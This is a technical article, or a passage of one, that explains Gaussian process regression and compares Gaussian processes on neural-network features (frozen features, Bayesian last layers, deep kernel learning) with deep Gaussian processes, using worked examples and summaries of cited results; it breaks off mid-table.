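# Gaussian processes on deep network features compared with deep Gaussian processes

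## Gaussian processes and two ways to make them deep

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. People use it to predict a quantity from measurements when they want an error bar with the prediction. Geostatisticians have long used GPs under the name kriging, and they are also common in robotics and experiment planning. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), gives a typical example in its chapter *Regression*. A GP predicts the torque at the first joint of a robot arm from 21 numbers, which are the positions, velocities and accelerations of the arm's seven joints. Its squared error on new movements was 1.1% of the variance of the torque, compared with 7.5% for linear regression.

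Those 21 numbers suit a GP because movements with similar numbers need similar torques. In a photograph of a face, however, a shift of a few pixels changes most of the pixel values, although the face is the same. A GP with a standard kernel (the function that sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated) compares the raw inputs. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) points out that most popular kernels can only adjust the degree of smoothing, so the GP learns no representation of the data.

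One common remedy is to pass the input through a neural network, a layered function with many adjustable weights, and put a single GP on the features it outputs. If the weights are held fixed, the model is a frozen-feature GP; if the network and the GP are trained together, it is deep kernel learning (DKL). The other common remedy is the deep Gaussian process (deep GP), a chain in which the random outputs of one GP are the inputs of the next. The first remedy models uncertainty only in the final GP, while a deep GP models it in every layer, and most of the practical differences between them follow from this.

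### From a kernel to a prediction

Pick any finite set of inputs. Under a GP, the function values at those inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. That is the whole definition, and two ingredients pin the distribution down: a mean function, which most authors set to zero, and the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) before any data arrive. The most popular kernel is the squared exponential,

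k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The signal variance s² sets how far the function deviates from zero. The lengthscale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their function values become only weakly correlated.

Now suppose there are N measurements y₁, …, y_N at inputs x₁, …, x_N, each equal to the function value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write K for the N × N matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and c for the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the data gives another Gaussian for f(x), with

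mean = cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c.

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value, k(x, x), minus the part the measurements account for.

For example, suppose we have a single measurement, y = 1 at x = 0, with lengthscale 1, signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. Then K + σ²I is the number 1.1, so the mean at x is k(x, 0)/1.1 and the variance is 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.1.

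| New input x | k(x, 0) | Mean of f(x) | Variance of f(x) | Variance of a new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

At x = 0 the mean is below 1 because part of the measurement may be noise. One lengthscale away the prediction is 0.55 ± 1.6 (two standard deviations), which is very uncertain. At x = 3 the measurement has almost no effect, and the mean and standard deviation are practically back at their prior values. More data reduce the uncertainty. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2026) gives an example in which noiseless samples of a signal at times 0, 1 and 2.5 are used to predict its value at time 2. The nearest sample gets a weight of 0.74, the next 0.33 and the farthest −0.10, and the variance drops from 1 to 0.30.

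The formula for the variance does not include the measured values y. If the measurement at x = 0 had been 5 instead of 1, the mean there would be 4.5 and the variance would still be 0.09. With the kernel settings held fixed, the error bar depends only on where the data lie and how the kernel measures nearness. So if nearness is computed from a neural network's features, the error bars are only as good as those features.

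The last two columns of the table separate two kinds of uncertainty. The variance of f(x) is epistemic, which means more data would remove it. The noise variance of 0.1 is aleatoric and remains however much data is collected. After n measurements at x = 0, the variance of f(0) is 0.1/(n + 0.1), which is 0.09 for one measurement and 0.01 for ten, but a further measurement still scatters around f(0) with variance 0.1. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect data or to hand the case to a person. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, a better sensor would help, but more of the same measurements would not.

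### The marginal likelihood

So far the lengthscale and the variances were simply given. In practice someone has to choose them, and the usual criterion is the marginal likelihood: the probability of the training targets after averaging over all functions that the GP allows. For Gaussian noise it has a closed form,

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (N/2) log 2π.

The first term measures data fit and is low when the kernel makes the pattern in the targets improbable. The second is a complexity penalty that does not depend on the targets. The determinant |K + σ²I| is large when the kernel lets the function values vary independently. Such a GP could produce almost any data set, so it assigns little probability to each one.

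If we add a second measurement at x = 1 to the example, we can compare a lengthscale of 1 with a lengthscale of 0.1, leaving out the constant. If the second value is also 1, the long lengthscale scores −0.59 for fit and +0.09 for complexity, a total of −0.50. The short one scores −0.91 and −0.10, a total of −1.00, so the long lengthscale has the higher total. If the second value is −1, the complexity terms don't change, but the long lengthscale's fit term falls to −2.03. Its total is then −1.94, lower than the short one's −1.00.

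Rasmussen and Williams ran the same comparison on a larger scale. They drew data from a GP with lengthscale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, then fixed the lengthscale at other values and chose the remaining settings by maximizing the marginal likelihood. At a lengthscale of 0.3, the fitted noise shrank to 0.00005 and the function varied rapidly to pass through every point. At 3, the noise grew to 0.89 and the function barely varied. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true settings than at either alternative. Rasmussen (2022) points out in the lecture slides *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* that a short lengthscale can fit the training data almost exactly and still have a lower marginal likelihood. This is why GP users often do without a validation set, though the protection against overfitting weakens when the settings include all the weights of a neural network,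 as Ober and colleagues found.

### Inducing points and the evidence lower bound

Exact prediction and the marginal likelihood both require work on an N × N matrix, at a cost that grows with N³. The usual way round this is a set of M inducing points, pseudo-inputs z₁, …, z_M with M much smaller than N. Let u be the function values at those points. The method keeps a Gaussian distribution q(u) with mean m and covariance S, and predicts everywhere else by interpolating from it. Writing Z for the inducing points and a(x) = k(Z, Z)⁻¹k(Z, x), and keeping the prior mean at zero, the formulas in Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, become

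mean = a(x)ᵀm

variance = k(x, x) − a(x)ᵀ(k(Z, Z) − S)a(x).

If S equals k(Z, Z), the data have not reduced the uncertainty about u, and the variance stays at its prior value. As S shrinks, the error bars narrow near the inducing points.

It remains to choose m, S and the locations Z. Variational inference does this by looking for the q closest to the true posterior, the distribution over functions given the data. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. That divergence is not computable here, because it contains the log p(y) that was too expensive in the first place. But Waxman and colleagues show in three lines of algebra that

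log p(y) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ true posterior).

The left side does not depend on q. Whatever raises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, and since the divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(y). For a GP with inducing points it is

ELBO = Σᵢ E[log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ))] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)),

where the expectation is over the predictions that q implies and p(u) is the GP prior at the inducing points. The sum rewards fit; the KL term charges for moving away from the prior. Because the first part is a sum over data points, a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it, and training can proceed batch by batch as it does for neural networks. The noise need not be Gaussian either, which opens the door to classification, where the exact formulas fail.

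In the single-measurement example, the tightness of the bound depends on where the inducing point is placed. The true log p(y) is −1.42. With one inducing point at x = 0, with mean 0.91 and variance 0.09, the ELBO is also −1.42. With the point at x = 3, no choice of m and S raises the ELBO above about −9.8. Optimising the locations along with the other parameters usually avoids such poor placements. Salimbeni and Deisenroth warn that the bound is also tighter for some kernel settings than for others, so choosing a kernel by the ELBO instead of the marginal likelihood favours settings that are easy to approximate.

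### Scoring an error bar

Accuracy alone cannot show whether an error bar is any good, so comparisons of these models rely on three further scores.

The log likelihood of held-out data is the log of the probability, or probability density, that the model gave to the values observed. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance v (noise included) and an actual value y, it is −½ log(2πv) − (y − μ)²/2v. Higher is better. If a new measurement at x = 3 in the example is 1, the GP, with variance 1.10, scores −1.41, while a model with the same mean and a variance of only 0.1 scores −4.67. If the measurement had equaled the mean, the overconfident model would have scored higher, 0.23 to −0.97, but that lead of 1.20 is smaller than its deficit of 3.26 when the measurement is 1. The score combines accuracy with the quality of the error bars, so a model with a lower average error can score higher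 despite worse calibration.

Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure for classifiers is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. If 600 of 1,000 images get 95% confidence and the model is right on 90% of those, while the other 400 get 60% and it is right on 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The best possible ECE is zero, but a useless model can also score about zero, for example by giving each of ten equally common classes 10% every time. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

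The third score measures how well the model's uncertainty separates foreign inputs, such as photographs of clothing given to a classifier of handwritten digits, from familiar ones. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen foreign input has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ordered, dividing every variance by a hundred leaves it unchanged, while the log likelihood may become much worse. The type of uncertainty used to order the inputs also matters. If it includes aleatoric uncertainty, a sloppy digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 will rank among the foreign inputs because it is ambiguous, even though it is familiar.

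### Fixed features or random layers

Let g be the feature extractor, the neural network without its output layer. The first construction replaces k(x, x′) with k(g(x), g(x′)) and changes nothing else. The second replaces the single random function with a chain of random functions, f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)) …). Each layer usually outputs several numbers, with an independent GP for each.

| | One GP on network features | Deep GP |
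|---|---|---|
| Construction | h(g(x)), where h is a GP; kernel k(g(x), g(x′)) | f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)) …), where every f is a GP |
| Random | h only | every layer |
| Single fitted values | weights of g, kernel settings, noise variance | kernel settings of each layer, noise variances |
| Prior joint distribution of the outputs | Gaussian | in general not Gaussian |
| Marginal likelihood under Gaussian noise | exact formula | approximations only, such as an ELBO |

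Calandra, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression*, stress that a GP on features is still a GP. The matrix of values k(g(xᵢ), g(xⱼ)) is the ordinary kernel matrix at the points g(x₁), …, g(x_N), so every formula above holds with g(x) in place of x. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, therefore offer their kernel as a drop-in replacement for the standard ones. The formulas don't carry over to a deep GP, because its first layer f₁ is random. For a fixed f₁, the outputs of a two-layer model at two inputs are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on how far apart f₁ maps the inputs. Averaging over f₁ mixes Gaussians with different covariances, and the mixture is not Gaussian.

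In exchange, the deep GP has uncertainty about the representation. A GP on features averages over many functions of a single set of features. Suppose g maps x = 3 to the same point as x = 0. In the running example, the prediction at x = 3 is then 0.91 with variance 0.09, as if someone had measured there, because the model can't distinguish the two inputs. A deep GP would also give weight to first layers that keep 0 and 3 apart, so its error bar at x = 3 should be wider. This argument assumes a good approximation to the posterior, which has been hard to obtain for deep GPs.

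Salimbeni and Deisenroth argue that putting a neural network inside the kernel brings back the problems of deep learning, such as the need for regularisation and for architectures tailored to each application, whereas a deep GP has very few settings to optimise. Wilson and colleagues see the architectures as an advantage, because convolutional networks already encode a great deal about images. They also objected that the deep GPs of the time needed demanding approximations and were rarely used with more than a few thousand training points. The objection about size is now much weaker, since Salimbeni and Deisenroth fitted a deep GP to a billion points two years later. The argument about images is stronger, because a plain squared-exponential layer has nothing specific to images built in.

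Both lines of work go back to 2007. In *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a deep belief net, a network that learns features from unlabelled data, on 12,000 images of face patches, and put a GP on its top layer to predict the angle of each face. With 1,000 labelled images, the typical error was 16.3 degrees on raw pixels, 11.2 on the frozen features, and 6.4 after they adjusted the network using the GP's marginal likelihood. Lawrence and Moore stacked GPs in the same year, but used a single best estimate of the hidden values. In *Deep Gaussian Processes* (2012), Damianou and Lawrence instead put a distribution over those values and derived a lower bound on the marginal likelihood for any number of layers. On a set of only 150 images of digits, the bound was best for the five-layer model, the deepest they tried. In 2014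 Calandra and colleagues trained the network and the GP together without pretraining, to handle jumps such as those that occur when a walking robot's foot strikes the ground. Wilson and colleagues then introduced the name "deep kernel learning" and an approximation that made it possible to train on 2 million examples. (Later papers cite these last three works by their publication dates, 2013 for the deep GP and 2016 for the other two.) Both constructions remain in use. *Active Learning for Manifold Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) builds on the 2014 model, and the 2026 tutorial by Waxman and colleagues presents deep kernels and deep GPs as alternatives.

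## A Gaussian process on the features of a frozen network

The simplest way to combine a neural network with a GP is to keep the network's weights fixed and use its features as the GP's inputs. The network has already been trained, perhaps for a different task and at great expense. The combined model takes little compute to build because the network processes each training input only once, producing an ordinary table of numbers for the GP to use.

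### The procedure

The first decision is which layer to use. Most people take the last hidden layer, because the network's own output is a weighted sum of its values. The choice can affect accuracy. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) describes GPs that predict the effects of mutations from the embeddings (feature vectors) of PoET-2, a protein model with two decoders. The average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.687 for embeddings from the decoder that uses context on both sides and 0.660 for those from the decoder that generates the sequence step by step.

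Features often number in the hundreds or thousands and have very different spreads, so practitioners usually standardise them. The lengthscale then has to suit the number of features. If D features are independent with variance 1, the squared distance between two inputs averages 2D. With 1,000 features and a lengthscale of 1, a typical squared-exponential kernel value is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so every input looks unrelated to every other. A lengthscale of √1000, about 32, raises the typical value to 0.37. Another option is to reduce the number of features first. The PoET-2 work does this with a singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

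The only settings left to fit are the lengthscale, the signal variance, the noise variance and perhaps a constant mean. Maximizing the marginal likelihood can set these with little danger of overfitting, because the network's weights are not among them. Prediction then uses the usual formulas, with inducing points if there are too many examples for exact inference.

If the network was trained on the same data as the GP, its features were already shaped by those labels, so the GP tends to estimate less noise than it would on new data. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) makes this point formally. PAC-Bayes theory bounds a model's error on new data, and the standard bounds for a last layer require features chosen independently of the sample. One remedy is to split the data between the network and the GP, which leaves less for each. A network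 pretrained on other data usually avoids the problem.

### A linear kernel gives Bayesian regression on the last layer

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = wᵀg(x), and give each of the D weights an independent Gaussian prior with variance s². Then f is a GP with the linear kernel

k(x, x′) = s² g(x)ᵀg(x′).

Write G for the N × D matrix of training features. Given the data, the weights have covariance V = (GᵀG/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹, and the prediction is

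mean = g(x)ᵀVGᵀy/σ²

variance = g(x)ᵀVg(x).

Bayesian linear regression on the network's D features gives exactly the same predictions as the GP formulas, but it requires inverting a D × D matrix instead of an N × N one, where N is the number of training points. Stephenson (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps*, uses this to do exact inference with computation that grows linearly with N, although the features there are trained for the purpose. The model is called a Bayesian last layer because it replaces the network's final weights with a distribution and keeps everything else fixed.

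For example, suppose there are two features, the prior and noise variances are both 1, and all 100 training inputs have the features (1, 0). Then GᵀG has 100 and 0 on its diagonal, and V has 1/101 and 1. The data determine the first weight to within about ±0.2 (two standard deviations) but leave the second as uncertain as before. The table compares the resulting error bars with those of a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and signal variance 1.

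| Features of the new input | Variance of f, linear kernel | Variance of f, squared-exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| (10, 0) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| (0, 10) | 100 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.64 |

With the linear kernel, the variance grows with the square of the feature vector's length, so a feature vector ten times as long in the same direction has 100 times the variance. With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance levels off at the signal variance.

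With the linear kernel, both the mean and the standard deviation grow with distance from the data. If the 100 measurements average 2, the mean is 1.98 at (1, 0) and 19.8 at (10, 0), about 20 standard deviations from zero in both cases. Under the model, the sign of f is therefore as certain at (10, 0) as at (1, 0). With the squared-exponential kernel, the mean returns to zero by (10, 0). The linear kernel also gives zero variance to any input that activates none of the features, however unusual the input is (last row). Adding a constant feature of 1, as most implementations do, raises that variance to 0.50.

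The squared-exponential kernel assumes that inputs with nearby feature vectors have similar outputs. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) discusses this assumption for chemistry, where the GP takes fixed embeddings from a language model as inputs and uses a Matérn kernel, a relative of the squared exponential that allows rougher functions. Such a GP can struggle unless experiments with similar embeddings already have similar outcomes, which a general-purpose language model doesn't guarantee. A linear kernel only requires the outcome to be roughly a weighted sum of the features.

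### Uncertainty about the features

Every error bar so far is computed as if g were certain, so it cannot reflect feature collapse, in which the network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Gaps in the training data cause a milder form of the problem. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that Bayesian last layers with conventionally trained features can drastically underestimate uncertainty in such gaps. Ordinary training does not reward features that vary there. To remedy this, Lorsung trains the features with several auxiliary outputs, which must all fit the data but are penalized for extrapolating alike, and then discards those outputs.

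Two papers at the same 2026 conference reach different conclusions about how much a Bayesian last layer loses by ignoring the earlier layers. Both compare it with a model that includes all the weights, at least approximately. Let J(x) be the list of derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight. A small change in the weights changes the output by J(x) times that change, so a Gaussian distribution over the changes gives a GP centred on the trained network, with kernel J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel. The derivatives with respect to the final weights are the features, so varying only those weights gives the linear kernel again.

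Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, first compared the marginal likelihoods of the last-layer and full kernels in theory, for random-weight networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of data points. The last-layer kernel was at a disadvantage only when the data points far outnumbered the features. This is common. For example, the image classifier ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, while ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. But when they trained small networks, the last-layer kernel overtook the full one.

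Their experiments support the same conclusion. On nine tabular regression data sets, the last-layer version had the better log likelihood on seven, though most of the differences were within the spread between runs. On four image classification tasks, neither version was consistently better at assigning higher uncertainty to wrong predictions or to predictions on inputs unlike the training data. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to classify film reviews. The AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones was 0.823 with the last layer and 0.842 with all layers, a difference again within the spread between runs. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours and 21 GB of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 GB for the all-layer version.

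Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues take this to suggest that a network's epistemic uncertainty lies in how it uses its features rather than in the features themselves. This claim is stronger than the experiments support, because both versions start from the same trained network and consider only small changes to its weights. Neither accounts for quite different features that would have fitted the data equally well. Deep ensembles, which train several networks from different starting points, do account for such features to some extent, and they scored best on the image tasks where the comparison included them.

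Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that the earlier layers do matter. Their method approximates the derivatives for the earlier layers as a matrix B times the last-layer features, with B fitted by least squares. They prove that this never makes the error bars narrower than those of a standard Bayesian last layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.029, and the AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The largest gain was in a decision problem where high rewards are rare and the model has to explore to find them. They measured the reward lost by not always making the best choice. In the hardest version of the problem, this loss was 55.8% of a random policy's with the standard last layer and 21.8% with the new method.

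However, their approximation gives the kernel g(x)ᵀ(I + BᵀB)g(x′), which is itself a Bayesian last layer with a wider prior on the final weights. A variational last layer also confines uncertainty to those weights but trains them differently. It had a loss of 24.4% on the same problem, a figure that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues took from earlier work. So it seems that much of the improvement comes from a better treatment of the last layer, and the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

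### GPs inside the frozen network

Another approach is to place GPs on the hidden units and propagate their uncertainty through the rest of the network. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA). A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, such as tanh. GAPA runs the training inputs through the network once, stores the weighted sums at a chosen layer, clusters them, and uses the cluster centres as inducing points. It then replaces each unit's fixed function with a GP.

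The prior mean of that GP is the original function, tanh, and the GP is conditioned on that function's own values. These values always match the prior mean, so the posterior mean is still tanh and the network's point predictions do not change. The variance comes from the usual GP formula, applied to the 50 nearest cluster centres, and is small near stored activations and large far from them.

Two rules then give the variances in the remaining layers. A weighted sum with weights W_ij turns input variances v_j into Σⱼ W_ij² v_j, and a nonlinear function multiplies the variance by the square of its slope. If two units have variances 0.2 and 0.1 and the next unit weights them by 2 and −1, the sum has variance 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.9. If the slope there is 0.5, the output variance is 0.5² × 0.9 = 0.225. This takes one pass and no sampling of the hidden units, but the rules treat the units in a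 layer as independent and every nonlinearity as locally linear.

The variance in GAPA measures how far an input's activations lie from the stored ones, since the function the GP is placed on, such as tanh, is already known exactly. GAPA sets the scale of this variance from the statistics of those activations, without using labels. One would therefore expect it to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at producing accurate probabilities, and the classification results mostly support this. With a ResNet-56 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, GAPA raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.924 to 0.953. The best competitor, an approximation to the full-network model described above, reached 0.960 but took 364 seconds for the test instead of 3.3. On familiar images, that competitor had a lower average negative log likelihood, at 0.188, than GAPA at 0.230 or the original network at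 0.252. On handwritten digits, GAPA raised the ECE from 0.005 to 0.016. For regression, GAPA also has a trained noise model, and it had the best log likelihood on all three large data sets.

Bergna and colleagues also attached GAPA to LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They stored about 12 million activations per chosen layer from Wikipedia text and used GAPA's epistemic uncertainty to tell Wikipedia text from other web text. With more than about 1,000 inducing points, GAPA beat the best possible rescaling of the model's output scores, even though they had tuned the rescaling on the test data. A last-layer method did no better than chance. Later layers generally worked better, though performance dipped in the middle of the network. But LLaMA had probably seen similar web text in training, so GAPA detected text that differed from the stored Wikipedia text, which LLaMA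 may still handle well.

### A GP on the errors of a frozen simulator

In engineering, the frozen network is often a neural operator, which maps the description of a physical problem, such as the shape of a car, to the solution of its equations at every point. The network already predicts this solution well, so the GP only has to model the remaining error. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad, 2026) fits a GP to the differences between the true solution and the prediction of a frozen operator called Transolver. The kernel multiplies similarities in position, in the problem's input function (where there is one) and in hidden features. A small trainable network transforms the hidden features first, so this is deep kernel learning on top of a frozen model.

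Features from the first, last and one intermediate layer performed as well as features from all eight layers together, and substantially better than those from any single layer. A simulation data set can have millions of points, so each training step uses a new random subset, typically of 5,000 points. Prediction combines the outputs of several GPs, each with its own subset, and gives more weight to the more certain ones.

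On a set of car shapes, the GP's average negative log likelihood was 2.84, compared with 4.16 for a deep ensemble and 33.6 for a method that puts a Gaussian around the operator's trained weights. The ensemble predicted more accurately, with a relative error of 7.7% against 8.5%, but adding the GP took about a tenth of the ensemble's extra training time. On airfoils, the GP's uncertainty was concentrated around the shock fronts, where the operator's errors were largest. The GP needs an operator whose hidden features correspond to points in space, which rules out some popular designs. The tests covered only steady problems with one output.

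### Features from foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data for others to reuse. Few users can afford to retrain one, so its features are an obvious choice of input for a GP. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report the most careful test of this so far in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took 16 frozen image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite images or everyday photographs, and four classification data sets of satellite and aerial images. They fitted an ordinary linear classifier and a GP classifier with inducing points to each encoder's features, then tested both on clean images and on images with simulated cloud at five levels of severity. With so many encoders, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

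The GP was difficult to fit. With a Matérn kernel, the results were unstable for several encoders. Lehmann and colleagues had to switch to a linear kernel and tune the number of input dimensions and the inducing points' starting positions before the accuracy came close to the ordinary classifier's.

Under heavy cloud, the GP roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by a single number fitted on held-out clean data, did not help. At the middle severity, the ECE for the satellite encoders went from 0.400 to 0.403. On clean images, the GP's ECE was 0.108, three times the ordinary classifier's 0.036. A uniform drop in confidence, which would help whenever accuracy collapses, can't fully explain the GP's improvement under cloud. At the heaviest cloud, the ordinary classifier's ECE was between 0.32 and 0.82 depending on the encoder,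 so halving it removes at least twice the 0.07 that the GP added on clean images. Average accuracy at that severity was down to 15%, however, so the GP's predictions would be of little use anyway. A user who mostly sees clear skies would be worse off with the GP.

A large training set creates another problem for a linear kernel on such features. In the two-feature example, a direction seen n times has variance 1/(n + 1), so after a million examples the variance is close to zero in every familiar direction and the model behaves like an ordinary classifier. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, prevent this by assuming that the final weights drift a little between batches of data. If the drift adds variance q per batch and each batch contributes precision (inverse variance) λ, the variance levels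 off near √(q/λ) instead of going to zero. The assumption is deliberately false for a frozen network, because the best final weights do not move.

They tested their method on frozen features from DINOv3, a family of general-purpose image models, against a temperature-scaled classifier and a variational last layer. Their method had the best accuracy and log likelihood on all five tasks with the largest DINOv3 model, but on only two with the smallest. They also measured how often each method accepted unfamiliar images as familiar when it was set to accept 95% of familiar images. On the largest model, the better of the other two methods made this error 1.4 to 3.2 times as often as theirs.

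## Training the network and the Gaussian process together

A frozen network's features were learned for its original training objective, and fitting the GP doesn't change them. Deep kernel learning (DKL) trains the features on the GP's objective instead. It treats the network's weights as kernel settings, like the lengthscale, and maximizes the marginal likelihood over all these settings at once. An ordinary kernel has only a handful of settings, but a network adds thousands or millions, and researchers disagree about how well the marginal likelihood protects against overfitting with that many.

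### How the gradient reaches the weights

Let L be the log marginal likelihood, w the network's weights and g the features, and let K now include the noise variance on its diagonal. Wilson and colleagues compute the gradient for the weights with the chain rule:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂K)(∂K/∂g)(∂g/∂w), where ∂L/∂K = ½(K⁻¹yyᵀK⁻¹ − K⁻¹).

Here ∂L/∂K is how L changes with each kernel value, ∂K/∂g is how the kernel values change with the features, and ∂g/∂w is how the features change with the weights. Backpropagation computes ∂g/∂w layer by layer, as in any neural network.

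For example, two training inputs whose features lie one lengthscale apart have a kernel value of 0.61 when the signal variance is 1. The table gives the gradient of L with respect to that value for a noise variance of 0.1, split into the parts from the data-fit term and the complexity penalty.

| Targets | From data fit | From complexity penalty | Total | Effect on the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
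| 1 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.53 | move together |
| 1 and −1 | −2.05 | 0.36 | −1.69 | move apart |

The complexity penalty moves the two inputs closer together regardless of their targets, but here the data-fit term is strong enough to move them apart when the targets differ. Much of the later dispute is about which term has the stronger effect.

### The stochastic variational form

Because of the inverse K⁻¹, a small batch of data does not give an unbiased estimate of this gradient, and the formula also requires Gaussian noise. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, removed both restrictions by maximizing the ELBO instead. Their method, SVDKL, places the inducing points in the feature space. With a random batch of B examples out of N, and T random draws of the function values u at the inducing points, the estimate is

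ELBO ≈ (N/TB) Σₜ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | fᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾) − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)),

where fᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the function value at example i implied by draw t. A single draw per step was enough in practice. Each step updates the network weights, the kernel settings and the distribution q(u) together.

For a problem with C classes, the network outputs C features and each feature gets its own GP. A trainable matrix mixes the C function values, and a softmax turns the results into class probabilities. Since each GP has only one input, its inducing points can lie on a regular grid, which allows fast algebra and makes it practical to use many of them. Ober and colleagues later used a simpler version in which each GP takes all the features as input and the inducing points are placed freely, with 1,000 of them for the larger problems.

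### Pretraining, then joint tuning

The usual recipe has three steps. The user trains the network alone with an ordinary loss, then fits a GP to its features with the weights fixed, and finally trains everything jointly on the GP's objective. After the second step the model is a frozen-feature GP, so the recipe gives a direct measure of what joint training adds. These are the accuracies that Wilson and colleagues reported in 2016:

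| Data set | Examples | Network alone | GP on the frozen network | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight delays | 5.9 million | 77.3% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Forest cover types | 581,012 | 82.4% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| Connect-4 positions | 67,557 | 80.5% | 81.1% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 50,000 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

In every row, joint tuning added more than the GP alone did. The log likelihood also improved from the frozen to the joint model, from −0.429 to −0.365 for forest cover types but only from −0.738 to −0.734 for CIFAR-10. The joint model started from a network that was already trained, so it is unclear how much of these gains comes from the GP's objective and how much from additional training.

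Pretraining matters most for large networks. Ober and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with a GP on top. It averaged 63% accuracy when trained from scratch and 79% after pretraining. When they gave the network 50 output features instead of 10, every run from scratch stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance. Pretraining was unnecessary for their small networks on tabular data.

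### Overfitting on 200 points

Wilson and colleagues claimed in their original DKL paper that the marginal likelihood calibrates the model's complexity automatically, "without the need for regularization or cross-validation". This argument works well for lengthscales, and the claim extends it to network weights. If the claim were true, models with a higher marginal likelihood should predict new data better.

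Ober and colleagues tested this first on a standard toy problem with one input and 200 data points. Their network had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features, smaller than Wilson and colleagues had recommended for a data set of that size. A plain squared-exponential GP gave a smooth, sensible curve, while DKL gave a jagged one that extrapolated wildly. The same network trained on squared error, with the same number of steps and learning rate, overfitted less than DKL.

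Training was also unstable. The marginal likelihood had large spikes, and five random starting points led to different final values and very different curves. A lower learning rate helped only slightly. Ober and colleagues found that the trained kernel assigned a correlation close to 1 between a given input and all the others. Solutions with less correlation had a lower marginal likelihood. On a smaller subset of the data, the overfitting and the correlation got worse.

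### Tabular data

They then compared five kinds of model on five regression data sets, with 20 random splits of each data set into training and test data. They computed gradients from the full training set for some models and from minibatches of 32 or 100 examples for others. The table shows the average log likelihood of the test data, where higher is better.

| Data set | Plain GP | Network, full batch | DKL, full batch | Network, minibatches | DKL, minibatches |
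|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.41 | −67.55 | −5.61 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | −2.63 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
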